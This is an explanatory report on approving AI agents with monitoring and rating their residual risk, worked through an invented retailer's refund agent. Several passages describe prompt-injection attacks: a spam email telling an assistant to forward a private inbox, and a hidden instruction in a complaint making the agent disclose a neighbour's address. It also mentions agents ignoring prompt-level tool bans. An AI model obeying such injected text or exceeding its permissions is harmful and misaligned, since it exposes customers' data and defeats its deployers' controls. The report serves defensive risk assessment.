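# Approval with Monitoring and the Acceptance of Residual Risk in AI Agents

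## AI agents, residual risk and the decisions open to a reviewer

Approval with monitoring lets an organisation deploy an AI agent only while specified monitoring continues and the results stay within set limits. It suits cases where the organisation judges the agent's remaining risk small enough to accept but cannot yet be sure. Organisations usually have a risk committee, a security officer or a manager review an agent before deployment, and that reviewer has options besides outright approval or rejection. Explaining these options requires terms from AI engineering, to describe what an agent is and can do, and from risk management, to describe what it means to accept a risk.

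### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans several steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. For example, a system that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, concludes that the shop owes the customer money and issues the refund is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a reply is not.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, divides an agent into components. The model is the language model, which interprets requests and chooses what to do. Instructions are ordinary-language text that sets the agent's role and constraints. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Planning is the model's trained ability to lay out a series of steps for a task. Tools, such as a database query, an email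 function or a payment service, connect the agent to other systems. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lists the same components except planning, which it treats as a capability of the whole system.

An agent's tools matter most to a reviewer. A language model on its own only produces text. To change a record or move money, the agent must make a tool call, which is one request to read from or act on another system. Ordinary software then carries out the request, so the organisation can intervene between the model's output and its effect on the world.

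IMDA also separates two properties that are easy to run together. Action-space is everything an agent is permitted and technically able to do through its tools and credentials. Autonomy is how far the agent decides when and how to act without a person's approval. Tools and the permissions on them fix the action-space; instructions and the degree of human involvement fix the autonomy. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent:

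| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists file directories; needs approval to read a specific file; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or along a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features without asking |

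The agent at the bottom left makes many decisions on its own but cannot damage a file. The one at the top right could do serious damage if the person approving its steps stopped paying attention. In rating risk, IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that make a failure worse, and autonomy among those that make a failure more likely. Some tools greatly expand the action-space. An agent that controls a computer and browser can do roughly whatever a person at that keyboard could do, even if nobody built a specific tool for it.

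### Risk before and after safeguards

Risk managers commonly measure a risk as likelihood times impact. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this product the exposure in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025). For example, a shop might have an agent that issues about 100 refunds a day. If testing suggests that one in a hundred is wrong, and a wrong refund costs $200 on average, the shop expects to lose $200 a day.

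That figure is the inherent risk, the risk of the deployment before any safeguards. NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* defines it as the risk an organisation faces when its managers have done nothing specific to make that risk more or less severe. Now the shop has its payment system reject any refund above $50, and any refund after the hundredth in a day. One wrong refund a day now costs at most $50. This is the residual risk, what remains after safeguards. One of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry *residual risk* covers what is left once risk responses "have been documented and performed", and the last word is worth holding on to in a review, because a safeguard that a team intends to build next quarter has not yet lowered anything. (NIST's 2025 guidance muddies this slightly by letting analysts count planned controls when they estimate likelihood and impact.)

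Risk tolerance is the maximum residual risk an organisation is willing to accept in a given activity. The shop might set it at $100 a day. NIST distinguishes tolerance from risk appetite, which is less precise. In its email example, the appetite is for email to be available for the large majority of the day, while the tolerance is for no interruption longer than five minutes in core hours. Only the tolerance statement is specific enough to tell when the service has exceeded the limit. Older texts blur the two terms, and NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011) uses "risk tolerance" for both.

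Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to bear a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. In the shop, the finance director signs a page agreeing to bear an expected loss of $50 a day. If nobody has stated the risk and agreed to bear it, running the agent is not acceptance. Open Security Architecture's *RA-07 Risk Response*, which reproduces a NIST security control, requires an appropriate justification or rationale for accepting a risk.

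An organisation can accept, avoid, mitigate, share or transfer a risk, according to NIST's glossary entry *risk response*. The shop could avoid the risk by never giving the agent a payment tool. It mitigated the risk with the $50 cap. It could share the loss with an insurer, or with the agent's supplier through a contract. Most real deployments combine these responses. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) states that some residual risk remains whatever the response, so an organisation that mitigates and shares a risk still ends up accepting the rest. Well before anyone applied risk acceptance to AI agents, the same text had organisations keep accepted deficiencies on file and monitor them for changes in threat, vulnerability, likelihood or impact.

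Residual risk is rarely trivial for AI agents. Khoo and colleagues expect "significant residual risk" even after an organisation has put several controls in place, and they give two common reasons. First, controls have weaknesses. A filter trained on past attacks, for example, may miss a new kind of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. Second, capabilities can create new risks when combined. An agent that can both read private files and send web requests carries a risk that neither ability carries alone.

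### The decisions open to a reviewer

In NIST's framework for government systems, the official in charge either authorises a system, with terms and conditions, or denies authorisation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists more specific actions that can follow an agent's evaluation: deploy or block it, raise or reduce its autonomy, escalate to human review, or roll back a change. For an agent's first review, it helps to distinguish five decisions: approve, approve with monitoring, approve a limited pilot, return for more safeguards, or refuse.

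Under plain approval, the organisation may keep logs, but the agent's permission to run does not depend on them. If logging fails on a Friday night, the agent keeps running and an engineer repairs the logging on Monday. Under approval with monitoring, the organisation accepted the risk partly because the agent would be monitored, so if monitoring fails, the agent has to stop or fall back to something narrower until monitoring is restored. An approval letter that says "the team will monitor performance" but does not make permission depend on that monitoring is a plain approval in practice.

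A limited pilot restricts the agent's users, tools or systems to produce evidence for a later decision. IMDA reports that in October 2025 GovTech released two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, only to its own employees and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less data. It also barred connections to external tool servers. During the pilot, GovTech built central logging and tested a process for approving tool servers, and only then began extending access to other agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow. Approval with monitoring, by contrast, lets the agent do its full intended job for all its intended users. The two can easily be combined, and a pilot would have little value without monitoring, but a pilot ends in a new decision whether or not anything goes wrong.

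A reviewer returns an agent for more safeguards when the residual risk is above tolerance but could plausibly be reduced. This often means restricting the actions the agent can take. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that many agents never get past experiments because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise, and that teams usually respond by narrowing what the agent can do until it fits a conventional risk assessment. As a result, the uses that survive are mostly narrow and procedural. A reviewer refuses an agent when no available safeguard would bring the risk within tolerance, or when the task never needed an agent. IMDA notes that fixed workflows serve some uses better.

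Approval with monitoring is easy to misuse with AI agents. Because it looks like a compromise, a reviewer under pressure may choose it when they should send the agent back. But if the residual risk exceeds tolerance on the day of the decision, a promise to monitor the agent does not bring that risk within tolerance. Monitoring lowers risk only to the extent that someone can act on a warning before much harm accumulates, and a reviewer should count it as a safeguard only to that extent.

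### Limits, human approval and monitoring

The phrase "human oversight" often covers three different arrangements. A limit makes an action impossible. For example, an agent whose database credentials carry no write permission cannot use them to delete a record, even if its own reasoning or a malicious instruction leads it to try. Human approval holds a single action until a person agrees to it. Monitoring lets the action happen, records it, and may lead to a response afterwards.

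An agent told in its prompt never to use a tool can still use it. Writing about the open-source assistant OpenClaw, IMDA warns that an agent may "forget" such safeguards or an attacker may bypass them, and advises blocking the tool call at system level instead. The payroll agent of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy firm, has more extensive controls. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer and names the records the agent may use. Secure hardware then checks every action against those terms before it takes effect.

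Human approval depends on how carefully the person giving it pays attention, and it tends to become less strict with use. By default, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command (an instruction typed directly to the operating system) can become permanent for a project. Permanent permission gives the agent more autonomy, because it no longer covers just a single action. Tencent partly compensates with real-time monitoring that triggers a new approval request when a familiar command appears in a suspicious form.

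Monitoring and limits can overlap. IMDA's "guardrails" include software that watches an agent's behaviour and can also block it. Such a check works as a limit if it always runs before the action and follows a fixed rule. If another model makes the judgement, the check will sometimes miss an action it should block, so a reviewer should not record that action as impossible.

Dayos, a Singapore-based firm that sells enterprise automation, uses all three arrangements at its own IT help desk. It replaced its ticketing system with an agent and sorted every type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of its recorded reasoning biweekly. For another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems,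 the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it before anything runs. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

Dayos justifies the top group by saying that every action in it is reversible. That holds well enough for a password reset but seems less sound for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted wrongly, but someone may already have read a file before the audit.

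### Why the decision belongs to low and medium risk

Approval with monitoring makes sense when the possible harm is bounded and the organisation is still unsure how often it will occur. Agents rated low to medium risk tend to meet both conditions.

The bound on harm comes first because monitoring works after the fact. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) calls a residual risk limited when there are credible limits to the harm the system can produce. In the refund example, the payment system sets those limits. Even if every refund in a day were wrong, the shop would lose 100 times $50, or $5,000. An organisation that can survive its worst day can use what monitoring finds to prevent a repeat. Where a single action could empty an account or take down a hospital's records, the first alert may arrive after the damage is complete. MSD, the pharmaceutical company, follows this logic in its internal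 rules, which IMDA reproduces. It grades agents on five levels of agency and requires technical measures beyond monitoring for the highest levels. Software that enforces policy while the agent runs must be in place before MSD enables that much autonomy.

Testing before deployment reduces the uncertainty but cannot remove it. An agent may respond differently to the same input on different runs, its task may take dozens of steps, and users will make requests that no tester thought of. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents work in environments that change unpredictably between sessions and even during them. IMDA adds that when several agents work together, some failures may appear only over time and under realistic conditions, so it recommends gradual release and continuous monitoring in addition to testing.

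The shop's rate of one wrong refund in a hundred came from tests with test customers. If real customers write vaguer complaints, or learn which phrases get money out of the agent, the true rate might be four in a hundred. That would raise the expected loss to $200 a day, twice what the shop said it would tolerate. More testing might have caught some of this, but only live use shows how real customers behave, and the $50 cap keeps the losses affordable while the shop finds out.

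An agent that only summarises internal meetings may be so harmless that monitoring it would be a greater burden than its errors, in which case approval without monitoring is enough. A low risk rating is still provisional, because someone assigned it before the agent had any real users, and monitoring can show that it was wrong. Monitoring can also show that the organisation misjudged its risk tolerance. NIST's 2011 guidance allows an organisation to reconsider its stated tolerance when the risk it actually runs shows that the statement does not match how it operates.

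## How an agent comes to be rated low or medium risk

A reviewer describes what the agent is for, lists its tools and data, judges how bad and how likely a failure would be, applies safeguards, and then rates the risk that remains. Published methods share most of these steps but differ in how they turn the judgements into a rating.

The running example is an invented retailer with invented figures. Its agent reads orders and customers' emails, decides whether the retailer owes a refund, and makes 2,000 refunds a week. Staff handle any requests after the 2,000th. The payment system rejects any refund above £50 and pays only to the card used for the order. The agent also writes a one-sentence explanation for the notice that the customer gets with each refund. In a test on 1,000 past requests, the agent got 5 wrong, or 0.5%, and the average wrong refund was £20. The retailer therefore expects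 10 wrong refunds a week, for a weekly loss of £200.

### Describing the use and listing the tools

The description determines what the rating covers. Under Australian government guidance, *3. Inherent risk assessment*, agencies rate an AI use by its intended scope and function, and must be clear about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the rating. The retailer's main assumption is that live customers will resemble the ones in its test. If the description is as vague as "customer service", a product team can add complaints and loyalty points to the agent's work without anyone noticing that the rating no longer fits.

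The list should cover every tool and data source, with what the agent can read or change through each. A working login does not settle what the agent may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the point that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions the organisation has authorised. The retailer finds that its agent logs in to the order database with an account made for call-centre staff, which opens every customer's orders, although the agent only needs those of the customer who wrote. (An agent that controls a whole computer defeats this step, because nobody can list everything it might do.)

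IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping the routes by which untrusted data can move through a system. The retailer's map is short. A customer's email goes into the model, and the model's output goes to the payment system and into the notice.

### Judging impact and likelihood

IMDA lists factors that affect the impact of a failure and factors that affect its likelihood. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

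| Factor | What makes the risk higher | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Tolerance of error | Mistakes are costly in this field, or critical processes depend on the agent | A wrong refund costs little |
| Sensitive data | The agent reads personal or confidential data, especially if it remembers them between sessions | Names, addresses and purchases; no lasting memory |
| External systems | The agent can leak data to outside services or overload them | Payment service and customers' inboxes |
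| Scope of actions | It can change data as well as read them, or has many actions to choose from | One action that changes anything: the refund |
| Reversibility | Its actions create obligations or are hard to undo | The retailer can rarely get a refund back |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | The agent plans its own work instead of following a set procedure | Follows a written refund policy but decides each case alone |
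| Task complexity | The task has many steps or needs fine judgement | Few steps, but some complaints are vague |
| Untrusted content | The agent reads material that outsiders control | Every customer email |
| Outside supplier | The organisation cannot see or control how the agent works | Bought-in model, other parts built in-house |
| System complexity | Several agents interact or feed back into one another | A single agent |

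IMDA lists external systems under both headings because data can leave and attacks can arrive through them. It attaches no weights or cut-offs to the factors, so two reviewers could fill in the same table and still disagree about the rating. They would likely disagree about the refund agent, because its payments are small and it has only one way to change anything, but it reads personal data and anyone can email it.

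### From capabilities to controls

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which Khoo and colleagues developed at GovTech, helps teams identify the safeguards an agent needs based on what it can do. A capability here is a kind of action the agent can carry out on its own, such as running code or making business transactions. Khoo and colleagues analyze capabilities rather than tools because several search tools may amount to one capability, while a single connector to the code-hosting service GitHub can provide many.

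Each capability leads to entries in a risk register. An entry combines a source of risk (a component of the agent, the system's design or a capability), a way of failing and the resulting hazard. The agent may fail by itself, an outsider may manipulate it, or one of its tools may malfunction. Several entries in the draft register closely fit the refund agent: transactions outside approved limits, exposure of personal data through a database, and prompt injection through malicious files or data.

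The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Every risk that reaches the organisation's threshold on both needs controls. For an agent that handles transactions, one recommended control is to let the agent only propose a transaction while separate software executes it. The retailer's payment system does this job when it checks the amount and the card.

Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents. For a research assistant, 38 risks apply. Thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood reduce these to 10, which require 17 controls. For a coding agent, 48 risks apply and 25 remain, partly because its company sets the likelihood threshold at 3.

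The threshold saves a lot of work, but it can remove risks that should stay on the list. Suppose the retailer scores a leak of customer data at 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood. Under either company's threshold, the team would drop the leak from its list and would not have to adopt any control for it. A careful reviewer would keep every risk with a top impact score, however unlikely it seemed.

The framework gives least help with residual risk, which Khoo and colleagues call intrinsically difficult to identify because it depends so heavily on the system. GovTech's companion guide, *For AI Developers*, offers no standard template, but suggests that teams consider how harm could still occur despite the controls and what the limits of those controls are. GovTech's developers did this for their own fact-checking agent. Web pages with hidden instructions might still get past the filters, so they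 planned to monitor the agent's outputs and its calls to other software for anomalies. They also planned to collect user feedback to catch false claims from early steps that later steps build on, and to run small pilots with subject experts because the agent might misjudge technical sources. These are sensible answers, but the framework's support so far consists of worked examples, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated it empirically.

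### Tools that are dangerous together

A team that checks capabilities one at a time may miss the combined risks that Khoo and colleagues warn of. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) provides a quick test for combinations that expose an agent to prompt injection. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse such attacks, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

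- It processes inputs that it cannot trust.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's email. A spam message contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the private contents of the inbox to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties, so removing any one stops it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or have a person check each draft before it goes out. If an agent needs all three at once, Meta says it should not run autonomously and needs at least human approval or another reliable form of validation.

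The refund agent has all three. Anyone can email it, the order database is private, and a refund moves money and sends the customer a notice. A customer could hide an instruction in a complaint telling the agent to look up a neighbour's order and quote the address in the notice. This risk is easy to overlook because few people think of a refund as a way of sending a message, and the £50 cap would not prevent it.

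The retailer therefore adds ordinary software that matches each email to a customer account, opens only that account's orders for the session, and sends the notice only to the address on the account. The agent can then tell customers only what they already know, unless the matching fails, for example because a clerk once merged two people's accounts. Together with the fixed checks on payments, this arguably amounts to the reliable validation Meta has in mind. A strict reviewer might still object that the matching software has become a single point of failure.

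An agent can pass Meta's test without being low risk. Meta notes that the test does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The retailer would lose its £200 a week even if every customer were honest.

### The risk matrix and Cox's criticism

Many organisations convert judgements of likelihood and impact into a rating with a risk matrix. The Australian Government's *3. Threshold assessment*, a form for rating uses of AI, contains this one:

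| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Almost certain** | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| **Likely** | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **Possible** | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **Unlikely** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Rare** | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The retailer rates wrong refunds as almost certain and insignificant, which makes them a medium risk. It rates a disclosure of customer data through faulty matching as unlikely and major, which is also a medium risk. The retailer gives the agent the highest of its separate ratings, so the agent is medium risk. Better accuracy would hardly help it reach low, because anything almost certain is rated at least medium on this matrix, even a weekly error of ten pence. If staff approved every refund, wrong payments might fall to "possible"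 and so to low, but then the agent would save much less work.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) found several mathematical faults in such tables. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different size. For example, the refund agent's regular £20 errors and a rare leak of personal data fell into the same category.

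A matrix can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the retailer defines "possible" as a 10% to 50% chance in a year, "likely" as 50% to 90%, "moderate" as a loss of £10,000 to £100,000, and "major" as a loss of £100,000 to £1 million. A 10% chance of losing £100,000 is possible and major, so it is rated high, although the expected loss is only £10,000. A 90% chance of losing £99,000 is likely and moderate, so it is rated medium, although the expected loss is about £89,000.

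Cox's most severe finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance, when the frequent harms are mild and the grave ones rare. For example, suppose likelihood and severity are scored from 0 to 1, and a risk is rated low if both are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. Among risks whose two scores add up to 0.75, one with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 rates medium, and the product of its scores is 0.035. Another, with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35, rates low, yet its product is 0.14, four times as large. Every medium risk in this group is smaller than every low one, so a coin toss would rank them better. The refund agent's risks are a mixture of this kind, and the blog Eight to Late (2009) notes in its explanation of Cox's paper that such mixtures are quite common.

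Risk matrices remain popular despite these problems. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes their popularity to simplicity, traffic-light colours and long use, and notes that people praise them most when they have little or no data. Someone reviewing a new agent is usually in that position. Cox advises caution rather than a ban, along with a careful explanation of the judgements inside the matrix. For the retailer, that would mean writing "about 10 a week, £20 each" next to "almost certain, insignificant".

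### Scoring schemes made for agents

Some newer schemes are designed to keep many mild risks from masking a serious one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and data sensitivity. (It is unrelated to GovTech's framework, which is also abbreviated ARC.) A single high score makes the agent high risk, and it is rated low risk only if all twelve scores are low.

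This handles the averaging problem well, but it makes the rating depend heavily on each score. Liu and colleagues rate their own example of an agent that makes payments as medium risk. They give it the lowest score for authority to act, which their rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. The highest score, for "full transaction execution authority", seems to fit an agent that executes payments better, and that one change would make it high risk. It is similarly unclear whether the refund agent's authority to pay up to £50 is "full". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and here the whole rating depends on how the scorer interprets that word.

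In other schemes, the decisive judgement is the choice of a weight. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent by multiplying impact by autonomy, then combining the result with a score for its tools. Impact times autonomy can contribute up to 30 points and tools up to 8, while an agent needs 15.2 to leave the lowest-risk tier. Tools alone therefore cannot move an agent out of that tier, however many it has, which should concern anyone who accepts the Rule of Two.

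Governments sometimes apply fixed rules to certain uses instead of scoring them. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that New South Wales automatically classes public-facing chatbots as high risk if they collect sensitive personal information. Queensland Government's *FAIRA LITE framework*, a short assessment for low-risk systems, excludes uses that pose a high risk to privacy or financial systems, or that could irreversibly change government data structures. Such rules are less precise than scoring, but a team cannot avoid them by adjusting a score.

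### Putting a number on residual risk

The alternative to ratings is to calculate. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, offer a formula for a single failure path, the chain of events that leads from a first fault to a final harm:

R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) ÷ K

R is the residual risk. F is how often the threat arises, Rᵢ is how reachable the weak point is, and E is how easily someone could exploit it. S is the severity of the final harm, and A reflects how much the harm spreads along the way. K measures how well the controls work. Karim and colleagues calculate it by taking the probability of a catastrophe within a set time under baseline conditions and dividing it by the probability with the controls in place. If the controls cut that probability from 10% to 5%, K is 2 and the residual risk halves.

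A control counts towards a risk's score only if it lies on the path to that harm. The £50 cap reduces the severity of a wrong refund but does not change the score for a data disclosure. A matrix makes this easier to miss, since a reviewer may feel that a well-protected agent deserves a better rating for every risk.

Karim and colleagues try the formula on a bank's agent that processes loan documents. K comes to 1.339 and the residual risk to 966,412. They warn that the scores do not correspond to financial or physical losses and are only good for comparison. In 5,000 simulated runs with uncertain inputs, the residual risk averaged 954,231, and one run in twenty gave more than about 2.3 million. They also add a penalty for time the agent might spend in a degraded state that nobody can observe. The penalty is negligible over the 0.75 seconds of the bank example but becomes the largest part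 of the score in a hospital scenario covering a 12-hour shift.

The formula's weakness is that experts assign its input values, so Cox's complaint about subjective inputs applies here too. Karim and colleagues list measurement in real deployments as future work. The formula also treats the factors in its numerator as independent, though a vulnerability that is easy to reach may well be easy to exploit too. Its advantage is that each guess has its own symbol, so a reviewer can dispute one without revisiting the others.

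Live data can replace some of the guesses. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) gives each class of threat its own likelihood, impact and remaining exposure after controls, and analysts can update the likelihood as incidents and attack test results come in. The simplest update pools old and new counts. The retailer began with 5 errors in 1,000 test requests. If the first live week brings 16 in 2,000, the pooled rate is 21 in 3,000, or 0.7%, and the expected loss rises from £200 to £280 a week. Pooling works for errors that happen every week, but it is much less useful for a disclosure that has not happened yet.

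### What the average leaves out

The £200 covers only wrong refunds. Suppose a matching fault sends several hundred customers each other's details, and dealing with it costs £52,000. This adds £1,000 to the average weekly loss if it happens once a year, £100 if it happens once in ten years, and £10 if it happens once in a century. The retailer's test of 1,000 requests is too small to distinguish these cases, because even a yearly disclosure would occur only once in about 104,000 refunds. The right average also would not describe any actual week, since nearly every week would cost nothing extra and one would cost £52,000. The retailer should rate disclosure separately from the £200, by how bad it could plausibly get.

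The rating also applies only to the agent as described. Suppose the retailer removes the £50 cap so that staff no longer have to handle larger claims, and its most expensive product costs £800. If the average wrong refund rises to £70, the expected loss becomes £700 a week, which may still look affordable. But if every refund in a week were wrong, the loss could now reach £1.6 million instead of £100,000. Fraud also probably becomes more likely, since a false claim can earn sixteen times as much. On the Australian matrix, a likely risk with major consequences is rated high.

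Now suppose the retailer keeps the cap but gives the agent a general email tool to ask couriers about lost parcels, and access to the full order database to help it spot people who claim too often. Both changes are reasonable, and neither affects the refund process. Together, though, they allow an instruction hidden in one customer's email to make the agent send everyone's order data to a stranger. The likelihood of disclosure rises from unlikely to possible and its impact from major to severe, which raises the rating to high.

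| Version of the agent | Expected weekly loss from wrong refunds | Most it could lose on refunds in a week | Whose data it could disclose | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | £200 | £100,000 | Customers whose emails the software mismatches | Medium |
| Without the £50 cap | £700 | £1.6 million | Customers whose emails the software mismatches | High |
| With the email tool and all orders | £200 | £100,000 | Every customer | High |

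The top and bottom rows have the same expected loss, £200, so a retailer that tracked only that figure would see no reason to rate the agent again.

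## Who accepts the residual risk and by what test

Before the refund agent can run with a medium rating, someone with authority has to agree that the retailer will bear the risk. That person needs a standard for judging whether the risk is small enough. Many organisations take such cases to a risk committee.

### A case before a risk committee

The business owner, here the head of customer service, submits the case. She wants the agent and will run it, so she has to supply the evidence: the list of tools and data, the test on 1,000 past requests, the rating, and proof that each safeguard already works. She also states the benefit, a saving of £1,500 a week. Staff spend about four minutes on each refund, so 2,000 refunds a week take about 133 hours and cost £2,000 at £15 an hour. The agent costs £500 a week to run.

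The other members look for faults in the case. Security checks whether the safeguards hold up against attacks and bad data. The team has tested the matching software, which ties each email to one customer's account, only on clean accounts. Security asks for a second test on accounts that clerks once merged, and in 3 of 400 cases the software opens the wrong person's orders. The committee postpones its decision for a week while the team changes the software to send all emails from merged accounts to staff.

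Legal looks for duties that the money figures leave out. The team had counted an error only when the agent made a payment the retailer did not owe. Wrongly refused refunds cost the retailer nothing, so they were not included in the £200 a week, but the customers may have a legal right to the money. Legal asks the team to check the refusals in the test as well, and to tell every refused customer how to reach a member of staff.

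The independent risk function, which does not report to customer service, checks the rating and the arithmetic. Its analyst points out that five errors is a small count, and that a true error rate of almost 1.2% could plausibly have produced so few by chance. At that rate the retailer would lose about £465 a week. She compares both figures with the retailer's tolerance, which is £500 a week in wrong refunds and no single risk rated above medium. The agent passes, though only narrowly on the higher figure. A disclosure of customer data is still a medium risk after the change to the software, because the Australian matrix gives a major harm the same rating whether it is unlikely or rare.

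The committee does not know whether live customers will behave like past ones, so it recommends approval with monitoring. The operations director, whom the board has authorised to accept medium risks, signs to accept the residual risk. He records the expected loss, the pessimistic loss, the tolerance, and the assumption that live customers will behave like past ones, which could prove wrong.

The director also records a dissent from the security lead, who wanted a pilot in one region first because another fault in the matching software could expose several hundred customers before anyone noticed. He answers that a pilot with a tenth of the refunds would take about ten times as long to reveal a fault that rare. That is true, but a pilot would also have exposed fewer people. If the fault does appear, whoever reviews the approval will know that someone foresaw it and why the director went ahead.

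Auditors don't vote on whether to approve an agent, because they would later be checking their own decision. Months after the vote, an auditor picks a few approvals and checks whether the committee followed its own rules, for instance whether anyone actually ran the test on merged accounts.

### How independent the challenge has to be

US bank supervisors have written about independent review for years, mainly for the statistical models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. Three federal agencies jointly issued the current text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. The new text calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The retailer's analyst would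 lack that standing if the head of customer service could ignore her.

The agencies judge a review by its rigour and effectiveness rather than by the reviewers' position in the organisation. A small firm could therefore use a knowledgeable colleague from finance, but a separate risk department that only checks whether the form is complete would not be enough. Position still matters somewhat, since the same guidance warns of conflicts of interest when a model's builders and its reviewers have different incentives. Internal audit generally evaluates whether the whole process works and does not repeat the validation.

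The guidance also allows something similar to approval with monitoring. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model earlier if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and adds controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Monitoring then compensates for the bank's unfinished review. The refund agent's committee had finished its review, but wanted monitoring because there were things it could not learn from any review.

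None of this formally applies to AI agents. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave banks to choose suitable controls for anything it does not cover. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, but it is not binding even on them. According to the notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of agentic AI.

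On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap for its own examiners with a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the office's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and it makes internal audit and independent challenge one of sixteen components for examiners to consider. It does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no enforceable requirements, and a bank may name accountable executives and use-case owners, give someone authority to approve at important stages, and vary the independence of its reviews with the possible consequences.

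In late 2026, the main guidance on model risk does not cover agents, and the text that does is advice to one supervisor's examiners. Banks still have reason to prepare answers, since *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners already ask about AI governance and kill switches in routine examinations. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports risk managers' warning that the US is substituting banks' own auditors for supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence.

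### The authorising official

In the US government, a named person accepts the risk of running a system. Under NIST's 2018 framework, an authorising official takes responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. A representative may do almost all the official's work, but only the official may make the decision and sign it. The Defense Department's instruction, as the security specialist Lon Berman quotes it, requires such an official for every information system. Berman found that most parts of the department had appointed one official for all their systems, while others, most notably the Army, had appointed several.

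Committees still have supporting roles in this model. NIST provides for a "risk executive", a person or group that keeps decisions consistent across the organisation. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Risk Management Framework (RMF) for Department of Air Force Information Technology (IT)* (2025) describes a board of people with different perspectives who check proposed changes to a system before they go to the authorising official for approval. The laboratory also makes an authorisation valid only once the system's owner has signed to acknowledge responsibility for it. At the retailer, the head of customer service could countersign in the same way as risk owner, the person who answers for the residual risk after approval. Having signed, she could not later say that the risk was the operations director's responsibility rather than hers.

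Organisations with hundreds of systems cannot send every one to their most senior people, so some delegate the acceptance of risk by its level. In a memorandum of 5 September 2024, the Department of the Air Force (2024) let subordinate authorising officials, at least colonels or civilians of similar grade, accept residual risk from very low to moderate. Plans to reduce high or very high risks had to go to a senior official, at least a brigadier general or a senior civilian executive. A senior official also had to oversee any case where a risk approved as low or moderate later rose to high.

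That last provision is important for approval with monitoring. The retailer's operations director may accept a medium risk, but if live data raised the rating to high, the decision would no longer be his, even if he remained confident.

The Air Force rule is a clear example of delegation by risk, but it is probably no longer in force. The memorandum was due to expire after one year, or sooner if the Air Force added its contents to the main instruction. A week before that year ended, the Air Force Research Laboratory still cited the main instruction by its original date of February 2020, which suggests that the Air Force had not updated it. The Pentagon has also announced a successor to the risk management framework on which the rule depended. Pomerleau reports in *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* that the Pentagon criticized the old framework for relying too heavily on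 static checklists and manual processes.

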